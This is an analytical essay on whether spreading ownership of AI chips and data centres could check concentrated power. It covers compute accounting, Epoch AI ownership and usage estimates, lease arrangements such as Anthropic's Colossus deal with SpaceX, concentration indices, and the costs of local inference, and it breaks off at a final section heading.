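# Distributing Ownership of AI Hardware as a Check on Power

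## What AI hardware is and why some want its ownership spread

Modern AI runs on specialised chips, and a handful of firms and states control most of the large sites that hold them. A number of technologists, writers and politicians want ownership of that hardware spread across many people, regions, public bodies and cooperatives. Some of them want more people to have access to good AI. Others want to limit political power, and argue that if enough separate owners held the machines, no company or government could use AI to rule without those owners' consent. Wider access does not achieve this second aim by itself, because people can use a free chatbot without having any control over the company that runs it.

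### Chips, data centres, training and inference

An AI model is a long list of numbers (its parameters, or weights) that a computer multiplies with the user's input. Ordinary processors do a few of these calculations at a time, while an AI chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU) or something similar, does many thousands at once, using numbers supplied by fast memory beside it. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs roughly a quadrillion (10^15) operations a second at the precision common in AI work and has 80 gigabytes of memory. Analysts convert other chips into "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s with the same peak speed, so that they can express the computing power of a mixed fleet as a single figure.

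A data centre houses thousands of such chips, connects them so that they can share one job, and powers and cools them. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) adds memory, networking, power, cooling, engineers' pay and repeated experiments to the cost of the chips, and argues that these fixed costs create a compounding advantage. Firms that can pay up front, or reserve scarce capacity years ahead, get better models, and revenue from those models funds the next round of building.

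People in the field call this capacity "compute", and they use it for training and inference. Training produces a model, and includes the experiments before the final run. Inference runs the finished model to answer a question or do a piece of work. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. One H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would need about 500 years to do this, and 10,000 of them would need 18 days. At two bytes per parameter, the finished model takes up 140 gigabytes, which just about fits on two H100s, so a small machine can be very useful for inference even if it is close to useless for training on its own.

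Compute also differs from the other ingredients of AI in how easily someone can control it. Garrido-Merchán (2026) observes in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* that copying a dataset leaves the original intact. The same is true of the weights of an open-weight model, which anyone may download and run. An hour of a chip's time, by contrast, goes to one job and can't be reused. Garrido-Merchán builds on a 2024 analysis by Girish Sastry and colleagues, who identified four properties that make compute governable: outsiders can detect large installations, they can count the chips, an owner can shut other people out, and very few firms make the chips. These properties can both help and hinder a plan to spread ownership, because an owner can keep others from using the chips, but someone stronger may be able to do the same to the owner.

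"Owning compute" can mean holding legal title to the chips, deciding what runs on them, or using their output. These roles often belong to different parties. For example, a pension fund might own the chips while a cloud company operates them and a hospital uses the output. Most of the confusion about dispersal comes from assuming that spreading one of these roles more widely also spreads the others.

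### The worry about rulers who no longer need people

States have depended on their populations for work, taxes and soldiers, which has given people some influence over governments even where elections were weak or absent. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) treats this dependence as an implicit force that keeps institutions serving people, alongside explicit ones such as voting and consumer choice. The paper notes that pay for labour has made up around 60% of US GDP for over a century. In its account, if AI does the work more cheaply, that share falls, states come to rely on taxes on AI profits, and governments have little reason to keep citizens represented. Ordinary competition is enough to cause this, in the paper's view, without anyone planning it.

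In *The Intelligence Curse*, the writer Luke Drago compares powerful actors with labour-replacing AI to countries that live off oil or minerals and neglect their people because the revenue does not come from them. He argues that these actors would also lose their incentive to invest in people. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison, names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and asserts that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia, where oil money pays for public jobs and services on a large scale. The Saudi case is arguably more instructive, because citizens there can live comfortably and still have no way of voting the government out.

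The token-tax paper concludes that legislatures should pass protections before governments lose the incentive to pass them. The case for spreading hardware ownership goes further. A government that pays everyone an income can stop paying, but people who own something the government needs might keep some leverage over the government after their labour has lost its value.

Spreading ownership might not preserve people's power. Kulveit and colleagues themselves describe a future in which people live well off capital ownership or redistribution but have less and less part in economic decisions, and they note that states can seize property. The premise that automation will weaken workers is also disputed. Mark Zuckerberg, who founded and runs Meta, expects people's abilities to grow at least as fast as automation, with plenty of jobs as a result. If he is right, workers will keep the leverage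 they have, and the hardware scheme will have insured against a loss that doesn't happen.

### Who proposes dispersal, and of what

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, floated "universal basic compute" on the All-In podcast in May 2024. In the transcript in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People*, he wondered whether everybody might get a slice of the compute of GPT-7, then a hypothetical model, to use, resell or donate to cancer research. He described the recipient as owning part of the productivity. TechSpot pointed out that he never went into further detail. Read literally, the slice is a claim on the output of machines that OpenAI or its suppliers would still own and run.

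By the spring of 2026 Altman had become less enthusiastic about basic income. Weeks, in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*, quotes him in favour of "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else". The proposals that followed were for owning shares, which is very different from owning chips. An OpenAI policy paper that April proposed a public wealth fund, and Altman had for some time been privately pitching a government stake to officials, according to Fortune (2026). In June Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public take 50% of companies such as OpenAI. According to *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman's private one-hour meeting* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026), Altman told Sanders that he wanted the public to have equity but could not support that threshold. Sanders's team chose 50% to give the public decision-making power. With a much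 smaller stake and ordinary voting rules, the public would collect dividends but other shareholders could outvote it. Economists call this milder version "universal basic capital", which *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes as a right to a share of capital income in place of a cash transfer.

Weeks objects to the whole approach because a compute allowance makes people customers, while a tax-funded benefit makes them citizens. Nobody can pay rent with compute, and the company that supplies it helps set the terms. Her model of collective ownership is Norway's oil fund, which is worth about $2 trillion and has a mandate set by parliament. The fund is a good answer to the question of who should share the money, but it does less to address the worry about rulers, because it depends on the same parliament whose incentives are in doubt.

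The Intelligence Curse, a 2025 essay series by Drago and Rudolf Laine, deals more directly with hardware. It sets out a programme under the headings avert, diffuse and democratize. "Avert" means hardening the world against AI catastrophes, partly so that governments have less excuse to centralise. "Diffuse" means building technology that keeps people economically useful for as long as possible and, after that, leaves them owning parts of the AI economy. Drago and Laine cite the personal computer as a precedent, arguing that without it computing would have gone on strengthening large companies and bureaucracies. They hope eventually for "a GPU in every home", but they recognise that good GPUs are expensive and that inference is cheap today because large operators pool the requests of many users. For the interim, they suggest confidential computing, in which a person rents space in someone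 else's data centre with technical guarantees of privacy, and better tools for groups that want to run their own clusters. Only the clusters give people control of a machine, since a data centre can stop renting to someone even if it keeps their data perfectly private.

In *All Watched Over*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2026) tells the same history with sympathy, from the hated IBM mainframes of the 1960s to the hobbyists behind the Apple II, but notes that AI is moving the other way. More resources produce more intelligence, so AI systems are growing and moving into ever larger data centres. Barak thinks societies can still choose decentralisation, but he does not expect shrinking hardware to bring it about. Hyperscalers (the few companies with very large fleets of data centres, such as Google and Amazon) also emerged even though personal computers reached nearly every desk.

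Zuckerberg's essay for Meta, *The Future is for Everyone* (10 August 2026), presents balance of power as the foundation of safety. He argues that courts would become less just if one person had a superintelligent lawyer, but fairer if everyone had one. In the interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he ranked centralisation above any specific risk that others raise. Meta's remedy is free and low-cost access, an auction for those who want to pay for more compute, and the release of some open-weight models. Meta, the other leading laboratories and the cloud companies would keep the data centres, build enough capacity and commit most of it to individuals' goals.

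The essay also contains an argument that complicates measuring power by share of chips. Zuckerberg allows that a self-improving AI might get 100 times or more intelligence from each gigawatt, so a system running on a fraction of the world's compute could be more powerful than all others combined. If the world's compute is 100 units, a laboratory with 5 of them and a hundredfold gain in efficiency would have an effective 500, against 95 for everyone else. At that multiplier, any holder of more than about 1% of compute comes out ahead, however evenly the rest is spread. Zuckerberg hopes several laboratories will achieve such gains at about the same time.

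None of these three programmes would redistribute existing hardware. Altman's 2024 idea and Zuckerberg's essay would give people use of hardware but not ownership. Altman's 2026 formula could include ownership if "in compute" comes to mean machines. Drago and Laine want many more people to own hardware, but they rely on falling prices and better tools rather than a legal transfer.

### How hardware might restrain someone

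Owners who do have machines can withhold them, much as workers withhold labour in a strike. This hurts the other party only if it cannot easily do without them. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models the economics. Where production can expand around a fixed stock of compute, the income that compute earns falls in the paper's numerical example from 64.28 to practically zero, and it no longer matters who owns it. Where compute puts a hard ceiling on output, its income rises from 445.50 to 606.53 and ownership still matters. The model deals with income and access to scarce goods, but the lesson seems to carry over to politics, since refusing to supply something of no value puts pressure on nobody. Even under a hard ceiling, the pressure may be brief. If the owners of 10% of compute all refuse at once, and the remaining 90% doubles every year, that growth replaces the lost compute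 in about eight weeks.

Owners can also run their own alternative to a supplier's service. This gives them an outside option, which is what a party can still obtain if negotiations fail. A town or union that can do its own inference does not have to accept a supplier's terms. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026) describes a way for strangers to pool a student's graphics card, a design studio's workstation at night and a school's idle computer lab into one inference service. The main difficulty is that a participant could return junk and collect the fee. The design therefore holds each worker's earnings as collateral during random audits, which makes cheating unprofitable as long as the audits catch cheats much more often than they flag honest workers. Pooling hardware does not supply a model, however, and an alternative that lags far behind the leading systems is a weak outside option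 against someone who has them.

The remaining route is the law of the place where the machines are. A state or town can tax a data centre, inspect it or refuse it a permit without owning any chips. Cappelletti and Kim report that, as of 2026, Ohio and Virginia have moved to reconsider their tax incentives, and Senator Josh Hawley wants no further building until the companies pay for their own power and water. Meta has responded to such opposition with a $1 billion fund for the communities that host its data centres, and in Richland Parish, Louisiana, tax revenue from its investment gave teachers a $50,000 bonus. These are real concessions, but they consist of money and services and give the hosts no say over what the machines compute. Hosts probably also have the most bargaining power before construction, when the company has not yet sunk its money into the site and can still lose it.

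### What a proposal has to satisfy

Dispersal can check power only if it meets four conditions. The owners must actually get hardware. They must be able to decide what runs on it and when it stops. They must be able to use it against a stronger party, by one of the routes above, and impose a loss that party would notice. And they must keep it for decades, through several generations of chips. If a scheme had an 80% chance of meeting each condition, and the chances were independent, it would have about a 41% chance of meeting all four.

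Most of the proposals fail at an early step in this chain. Recipients of universal basic compute direct only their own requests. Minority shareholders own part of a company, but the company directs the hardware on everyone's behalf. People with a GPU at home both possess and direct it, but for it to act as a check on power, it must also matter to someone who has a hundred thousand GPUs.

The condition the proposals discuss least is that ownership must stay spread over time. Drago and Laine touch on it in a note about Russia in the 1990s, where a rapid change of economic system let a few oligarchs acquire the country's resources. The Russian government had begun by dispersing ownership. From 1992 it issued privatisation vouchers to the whole population, but many people were short of cash and sold theirs for very little. The same could happen with Altman's slice of compute, which its holder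 may resell.

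## Measuring who owns, operates and uses the hardware

A scheme for distributing ownership of AI hardware needs a baseline to show how much has to change hands and, ten years later, whether ownership has become concentrated again, as it did in Russia. Compiling the baseline means counting chips in a common unit and finding out who owns, operates and uses each batch. Nearly all of these figures have to be estimated, so each estimate needs a range.

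### Counting the chips and finding their owners

The fullest public count comes from Epoch AI, a research group. To work out H100-equivalents, it divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations (low-precision arithmetic that AI chips do quickly) by the H100's rate, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 runs at about 2.3 times the H100's rate, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion ignores memory and software, and Epoch AI considers it most accurate for training, where arithmetic speed is usually the bottleneck. A town that wants machines for inference should also record their memory.

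No public register of chip owners exists, so Epoch AI estimates ownership from sales. It uses chip makers' revenue and average prices to estimate roughly how many chips were sold. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch divides that half among them using analysts' estimates, which it checks against the companies' capital spending. For 2025, it attributes about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue to Microsoft, 13% to Meta, 9% each to Amazon and Google, and 7–8% to Oracle. It counts Google and Amazon as the owners of the chips they design for themselves. When a developer rents chips from a cloud company, Epoch counts the cloud company as the owner.

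By this method, Epoch AI finds that the five hyperscalers' share of the world's AI compute rose from 63% in the first quarter of 2024 to 71% in the last quarter of 2025, where the series ends because the figures for early 2026 were not final. Google held about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google's own chips made up almost 4 million of these, with an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. An earlier Epoch AI summary put the five companies' share at the start of 2024 at about 60%, so revisions can shift the figure by about three points. That is large relative to an eight-point rise, but the share rises in both versions.

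Timing is another source of error. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a firm that assembles servers, and the chips may not start running for months. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million were running if the delay between sale and use was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two.

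Ownership can also be unclear. Outside investors own part of Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis that Epoch credits to Elon Musk's AI company xAI for simplicity. A company that owns its chips may have pledged them to a lender. Epoch estimates that smugglers took between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China in 2024 and 2025. A count based on official sales will list most of these chips under the wrong owner.

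The estimated ranges for two companies' chip holdings can overlap even when there is little doubt about which company has more. Much of the uncertainty about Microsoft's and Meta's holdings, for example, comes from uncertainty about how many chips Nvidia sold in total, and if Nvidia sold more, both companies probably have more.

### What the developers use

Epoch began publishing a separate count of users in September 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates of the compute that five frontier developers used for research, training and inference in December 2025:

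| Developer | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million, which is 38% of the compute in operation if chips take one quarter to install and 51% if they take two. With the one-quarter delay, the lower ends of the estimates add up to 27% and the upper ends to 55%, although all five estimates are unlikely to be that far off in the same direction. Epoch's conclusion that these developers probably used less than half of world compute seems right to me as a best guess, but it depends on how quickly chips are installed.

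OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, a company that specialises in AI cloud services. DeepMind and Meta's laboratory use machines owned by their parent companies, but those companies also need chips to select posts and advertisements, and Google assigns about half of its AI compute to its cloud business. A single site can involve several companies. At Abilene in Texas, the developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own or co-own the site, Oracle reportedly buys all the chips, and OpenAI uses them but has no ownership stake that Epoch knows of.

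This division may not last. Anthropic has ordered $21 billion of Google's TPUs, and Epoch's figures imply that about 600,000 could arrive in 2026. At 2.3 H100-equivalents each, they would provide more computing capacity than all the hardware Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. It is less clear whether Anthropic will own much of its new capacity. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes a plan for "its own" data centres in which partners secure and manage the sites and Anthropic leases the compute for five years.

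### Colossus 1: one developer's machines, another developer's work

xAI built Colossus 1 in Memphis in 2024 to train its model Grok, and later became part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. In May 2026 Anthropic, a direct competitor, announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it would use all of the site's capacity. That meant over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and more than 300 megawatts of power, or about 300,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch's estimate.

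Musk said that SpaceX could spare the site because it had moved its training to Colossus 2. But Bloomberg reported that SpaceX had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to its other data centres, according to Constantin (2026) in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago*, writes that Grok also had too few users to fill Colossus 1.

The lease doesn't change a table of owners, because SpaceX still owns all the chips, but it moves 300,000 H100-equivalents from SpaceX to Anthropic in a table of users. With everything else as it was in December 2025, SpaceX's own use would fall by about half, to 315,000, and Anthropic's would rise to 1.49 million, close behind DeepMind's.

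Operation is harder to assign, because the two companies share it. Anthropic chooses the models and jobs that run each day, while SpaceX controls the site and can eventually take it back. How soon depends on terms that have changed repeatedly. In May, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 and that either side could leave on 90 days' notice. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* reported that Musk then described the deal as a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice after that, and said SpaceX "might need it back". Anyone who had recorded a three-year lease in May would have greatly overstated how secure Anthropic's access to the hardware was.

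By October, Anthropic and SpaceX had expanded the deal to cover more of SpaceX's hardware. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) analyzed both companies' filings in its newsletter piece *Anthropic and SpaceX* and puts the new price at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything. Neither company can cancel the first agreement before January 2027 or the second before March, and a company that wants to cancel must then give 90 days' notice.

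Musk has also claimed a right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. Roytburg could not establish whether the contract contains such a clause. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that Musk would presumably decide what counts as harm.

Once the fixed periods of their agreements end, SpaceX probably has more bargaining power than Anthropic for as long as chips are scarce. SpaceX told the US securities regulator in June that it could easily find other customers for the capacity because compute was scarce. Anthropic might have more difficulty replacing it, since *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) finds that the agreements can end before much of Anthropic's other new capacity arrives. But SpaceX also needs the rent. One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, and *SpaceX earns billions renting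 AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the two companies together bring in more than half. If there were a glut of chips, Anthropic could move to a cheaper provider, and SpaceX would have an expensive site standing idle.

The same reasoning applies to smaller owners. If a cooperative leased its chips to a hyperscaler for their whole working life, with no right to end the lease early, the ownership figures would still count the cooperative as the owner, but it could never lawfully withhold the chips.

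### Development, services and control

Hardware figures also don't show whose models run on the machines. In *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, Matthew Barnett separates the concentration of development (how few organisations make the leading models), of services (how few companies host them for others) and of control (how few people decide what the systems do). He thought development was becoming concentrated and services were consolidating, but control was more diffuse because many users direct the AI systems they rent. By his definitions, if a thousand towns ran one company's model on their own chips, services would be dispersed but development would be concentrated.

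A commenter objected that these form a chain of dependency, in which whoever dominates development or services can cut everyone else off, so users have control only while the companies allow it. Barnett replied that Amazon has the final say over its cloud servers in a conflict, but leaves customers largely free to run what they like because it needs their money. He added that contracts and law could protect users further. But he accepted that people might wrongly believe control was dispersed.

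Barnett's reply describes ordinary commerce well, and SpaceX's reliance on rent fits it. The reply is much weaker if the stronger party no longer needs its customers, which is the situation that worries advocates of dispersal. The customers' freedom would then depend on contracts and law, which the stronger party might be able to change. A baseline should therefore list users' day-to-day control separately from the power to cut them off.

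### Putting concentration into one number

The simplest measure is the top-five share, which adds up the holdings of the five largest owners. Epoch's figure for the end of 2025 is 71%. The share would also be 71% if one company held 67% and four others held 1% each, so economists often use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) as well, which squares each owner's percentage share and adds the results. The HHI is 10,000 when one owner holds everything and 100 when a hundred owners hold equal shares.

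Epoch estimates that Google has about 25% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold, and that Meta has 2.3 million, or about 11.5%. That leaves roughly 34.5% of the total for the rest of the top five, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. The split between these three below is an assumption based on their purchases from Nvidia, with an allowance for Amazon's own chips.

| Owner | Share (%) | Share squared |
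|---|---|---|
| Google | 25 | 625 |
| Microsoft (assumed) | 18 | 324 |
| Meta | 11.5 | 132 |
| Amazon (assumed) | 11 | 121 |
| Oracle (assumed) | 5.5 | 30 |
| CoreWeave | 4.3 | 18 |
| xAI | 2.8 | 8 |
| Total | 78 | 1,258 |

The other 22% adds almost nothing to the index if many small owners hold it, and about 90 points if each owner holds as much as CoreWeave. The index is therefore around 1,300, about the same as for a market with eight equal owners. Dividing the 34.5 percentage points evenly would lower the index by about 80, and giving Microsoft 22 of them would raise it by about 90. The 2023 US merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated above 1,800, so compute ownership is below that threshold. But regulators chose the threshold to assess competition between sellers, and it is a poor guide to whether anyone could resist a government or a dominant company.

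The result also depends on which layer is measured, such as chip designers or users. Nvidia designed most of the world's AI compute, so an index by chip designer would exceed 2,500. In an index by user, the five frontier developers contribute only about 325 points under the one-quarter delay, and nobody has a good breakdown of the remaining users.

Neither measure accounts for ties between the parties. Microsoft, Amazon and Google supply Anthropic, compete with it, buy its products and own shares in it, as Forlini notes. Large fund managers such as Vanguard and BlackRock hold shares in all the big hyperscalers. *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026) describes another developer, Reflection AI, paying SpaceX $150 million a month for compute, with Nvidia on both sides of the trade. These ties make it unsafe to count each company as an independent check on the others, though they don't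 prove that the companies act together.

Contracts can undo a dispersal scheme without changing the ownership index. Suppose a law cut Google's share of world compute from 25% to 15% and divided the difference equally among a thousand towns. The ownership index would drop by 400 points. An index of operators would drop by only 300 if the towns all hired one new company to run their chips, and would not drop at all if they hired Google.

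## Choosing between hardware for training models and hardware for running them

The owner of 10,000 H100-equivalents may be using them to train next year's model or to answer a hospital's questions today, and a table of who owns the chips doesn't distinguish between these uses. Training hardware gives its owner some influence over which models will exist, while inference hardware gives influence over whether people can get today's work done. Training and inference need different sites, staff and networks, so anyone planning to disperse ownership on a limited budget has to decide which to prioritize.

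### What an owner could withhold

An owner of training hardware can refuse to let a developer train new models on it. The developer's existing models keep running on other machines, so the refusal hurts it only months later, when its next model is late and its rivals catch up. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model performed at a level that a public proprietary model had reached 93 days earlier. A leading developer that could train nothing for three months would therefore lose roughly its whole public lead over models that anyone can download. It could withstand the refusal for longer if it had stronger unreleased models.

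The developer could also look for other machines. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train. At 40% of peak speed, 200,000 H100s in one place would do that in about ten weeks, and that many H100s is only 1% of the compute sold by the end of 2025. Owners could stop a run of that size only if nearly all of those with a large enough cluster refused, although far fewer refusals could slow a developer down. An owner who wanted to train a model would need data, researchers and fast links between the machines as well as the chips and, with Nvidia's GB200 chips, about 165 megawatts of power for the computing equipment.

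An owner of inference hardware, which runs trained models, can stop a service within seconds, and the disruption this causes depends on how much work AI is doing. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing capacity now being built could support more AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) than the United States has workers. In an economy that relied on those agents, switching off the hardware would stop work much as a general strike does.

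Switching to another provider of inference is easy on the software side. vLLM, a free program for running open-weight models, accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's service, so a customer can often switch by changing an address and a model name. Finding spare capacity is harder. In Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimate that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the supply of inference. But a government or a large company that lost some inference could outbid schools and small firms for what remained, and the strike would then hurt those bystanders most.

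Hardware owners also need less to run a model than to train one. With the weights, a few engineers and a reliable power supply, they can run a finished model without training data or research staff.

### The same chips do both jobs

OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between inference and R&D, including training, according to Epoch AI. In 2024, R&D had taken the larger share. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

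Most research compute goes to work other than the final training runs that produce named models. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, by Jean-Stanislas Denain and Cheryl Wu, lists experiments at various scales, generating synthetic data, and training models that the company never releases. If final runs take less than half of research compute, they took less than about a quarter of OpenAI's total compute in 2025. Following is therefore cheaper than leading, because a follower can skip many of the experiments that failed.

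The same chips can train and run models because the arithmetic is largely the same. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, two to run the model forwards and four to work out how to correct the parameters. Inference needs only the first two. Some research is also inference, as when a model writes synthetic data to train its successor. The hardware differs mainly in how the chips are connected. Thousands of chips training one model must constantly exchange results over fast links, while separate copies of a finished model can run in different towns without communicating. The owner of a training cluster can therefore switch it to inference by loading finished weights, but combining a thousand scattered servers into a training cluster is much harder.

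A developer under pressure can use this flexibility to protect its services. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana had about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and presumes that Anthropic was its only or main user. That was about 40% of Anthropic's compute on the median estimate. If Amazon had shut the campus down, Anthropic would have kept about 60% of its compute. Inference took less than half, so Anthropic could in principle have kept every service running by stopping its research. In practice, it would have needed time to move jobs between different makes of chip, and if its total compute was at the low end of Epoch's range, the campus provided more than half of it. Still, an owner who tries to cut off a developer's services may only delay its next model.

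A developer could also move chips from serving customers to research if it believed it was close to a decisive advance. Cloud companies run some inference on the developer's behalf, and Epoch AI notes that the developer may be unable to reassign those machines to research. It estimates that they account for roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute. Most customers of the big developers lack this protection, and a law reserving a large linked cluster for inference would protect them only as long as someone enforced it.

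### The case for spreading inference

Small sites can do inference well, and open-weight models are available for them to run. Gretzinger argues in *The Chip, Not the Code* that this is the part of decentralised AI that already works, since no single company or government can turn off a model if thousands of people in many countries hold its weights and serve it themselves. Gretzinger is otherwise sceptical of decentralisation, which makes the concession more persuasive.

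Much of the hardware for running models is already in people's homes. Dunnmon, Narayan and colleagues, in *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference*, estimate that Americans own 70 to 80 million PCs and Macs with AI accelerators, which sit idle most of the day. They cite a study in which models with fewer than 20 billion parameters correctly answered 88.7% of single-turn chat and reasoning queries. A router that sent each query to the smallest local model able to answer it, or to the cloud if none could, cut energy use by 64% and cost by 59% compared with using only the cloud. They also argue that inference spread over millions of devices is harder for a cyberattack or power failure to stop.

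Single-turn questions are easier than long tasks, however. An agent that works for hours has many chances to go wrong, and a model that fails on one question in nine would often do so. The router also sends the hardest queries to the cloud, so the user still depends on a large company for them.

Dunnmon and colleagues, who want the United States to outcompete China, list as one benefit of local inference that it frees scarce data-centre capacity for training. That benefit is in tension with the aim of limiting power. If households ran routine queries on their own hardware, the hyperscalers and the developers who rent from them could use more of their chips to train stronger models. Households would gain some independence, but the companies might extend their lead.

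### How far behind open-weight models are

An owner who runs open-weight models gives up some capability, and estimates of how much vary with the test. Raschka used a general index and, for each open-weight model, looked for the first day a publicly available proprietary model had matched its score. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects results on narrower skills. *How far behind are open models?* pools 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions.

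| Source and test | Lag |
|---|---|
| Raschka: best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka: best US open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, 3 December 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI: general index, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI: cyber skills, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI: furniture assembly from photos, September 2026 | about 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*: public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
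| *How far behind are open models?*: private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The longer lag on private benchmarks suggests that public ones overstate how capable open-weight models are, perhaps because developers can tune their models for tests they have seen. Results from real use also suggest this. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Kimi scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index in October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. But on Agent Arena, which ranks models by how they perform in users' actual agent sessions, Kimi came first among open-weight models and only thirteenth overall, according to 问舟 (2026) in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. A lag of three months is probably optimistic for the best open-weight model, and six to ten months is a safer assumption for hard or unfamiliar work.

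A lag of several months can mean a large difference in ability. Scores on Epoch AI's furniture test rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. If the rise was steady, a model seven months behind would score about 36 points lower than the leader.

### What a local deployment costs

A town hall could run DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large open-weight model, on one server with eight Nvidia B200 chips. Lambda, a company that rents out AI servers, tested such a server with 32 requests at once. Each request contained 8,192 tokens, about the length of a 12-page document, and got an answer of 2,048 tokens. The server produced 912 output tokens a second, which is about 1,600 answers an hour, or 12,800 in an eight-hour day. If each employee makes 40 such requests a day and the town keeps half the capacity free for busy moments, the server can support 160 people. It could instead run 32 agents continuously.

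The columnist 快刀青衣 (2026), in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*, estimates that 64 top-end accelerators cost about 17 million yuan, or roughly $38,000 each, so eight would cost about $300,000. The estimate of the server's power use is based on Epoch AI's figures for a similar chip, with 30% added for cooling. The four-year life, the electricity price and the engineer's time are assumptions.

| Item | Cost per year |
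|---|---|
| Server, $300,000 spread over four years | $75,000 |
| Electricity, 19 kilowatts at 12 cents a kilowatt-hour | $20,000 |
| Part of an engineer's time | $100,000 |
| Total | $195,000 |

That comes to about $1,200 a year for each of the 160 staff. DeepSeek's own service is far cheaper. At the July 2026 prices quoted by Spheron, another chip-rental company, each request would cost about half a cent, and a year's work for the whole office about $8,600. Even a server kept busy day and night would do only about $75,000 worth of work a year at those prices. Spheron has a strong incentive to promote self-hosting, but it concludes that the reason to do it is privacy, not cost, since DeepSeek stores data from its service in China and trains on it by default.

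The town is therefore paying around $186,000 a year for independence. That is a lot for software but modest compared with the salaries of 160 people, and a town that expected its supplier to exploit it might think it worthwhile. A second server, to keep the office running if the first fails, would add another $95,000. Renting is no cheaper. Eight of the slightly newer B300 chips would cost about $298,000 a year at the retail price of $4.25 per chip-hour in SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300*, and the rental company could switch them off.

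Kimi K3.1 Pro needs more because it has 2.8 trillion parameters, like its predecessor Kimi K3, and takes up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports that K3 barely fits on one server with eight B300s and needs at least 16 of the older B200s. vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a setup guide, includes a configuration of two eight-chip AMD servers for 48 simultaneous sessions. Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes Kimi, recommends 64 or more accelerators, which is the basis for the columnist's 17 million yuan. The columnist's figure of 45 kilowatts for those chips looks too low, because it allows about 700 watts each, while Epoch AI puts a GB300 chip with its share of the server at 1,944 watts. At that rate, 64 chips would draw about 124 kilowatts before cooling. Hyperstack, a cloud company, ran K3 on 32 older H100s for $64 an hour. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Flash* gives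 instructions for running a smaller model on a desk-side machine with a single chip.

If a thousand towns each bought the eight-chip server, they would together own about 20,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.1% of the compute sold by the end of 2025. That would let 160,000 public employees keep working if a supplier cut them off. The towns would then have an outside option but almost nothing to withhold, because nobody else would notice if they switched their servers off. A scheme can therefore start small if it is meant to let owners refuse a stronger party's terms, but it needs a share of compute hundreds of times larger if it is meant to let them impose losses on that party.

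### Depending on the next release

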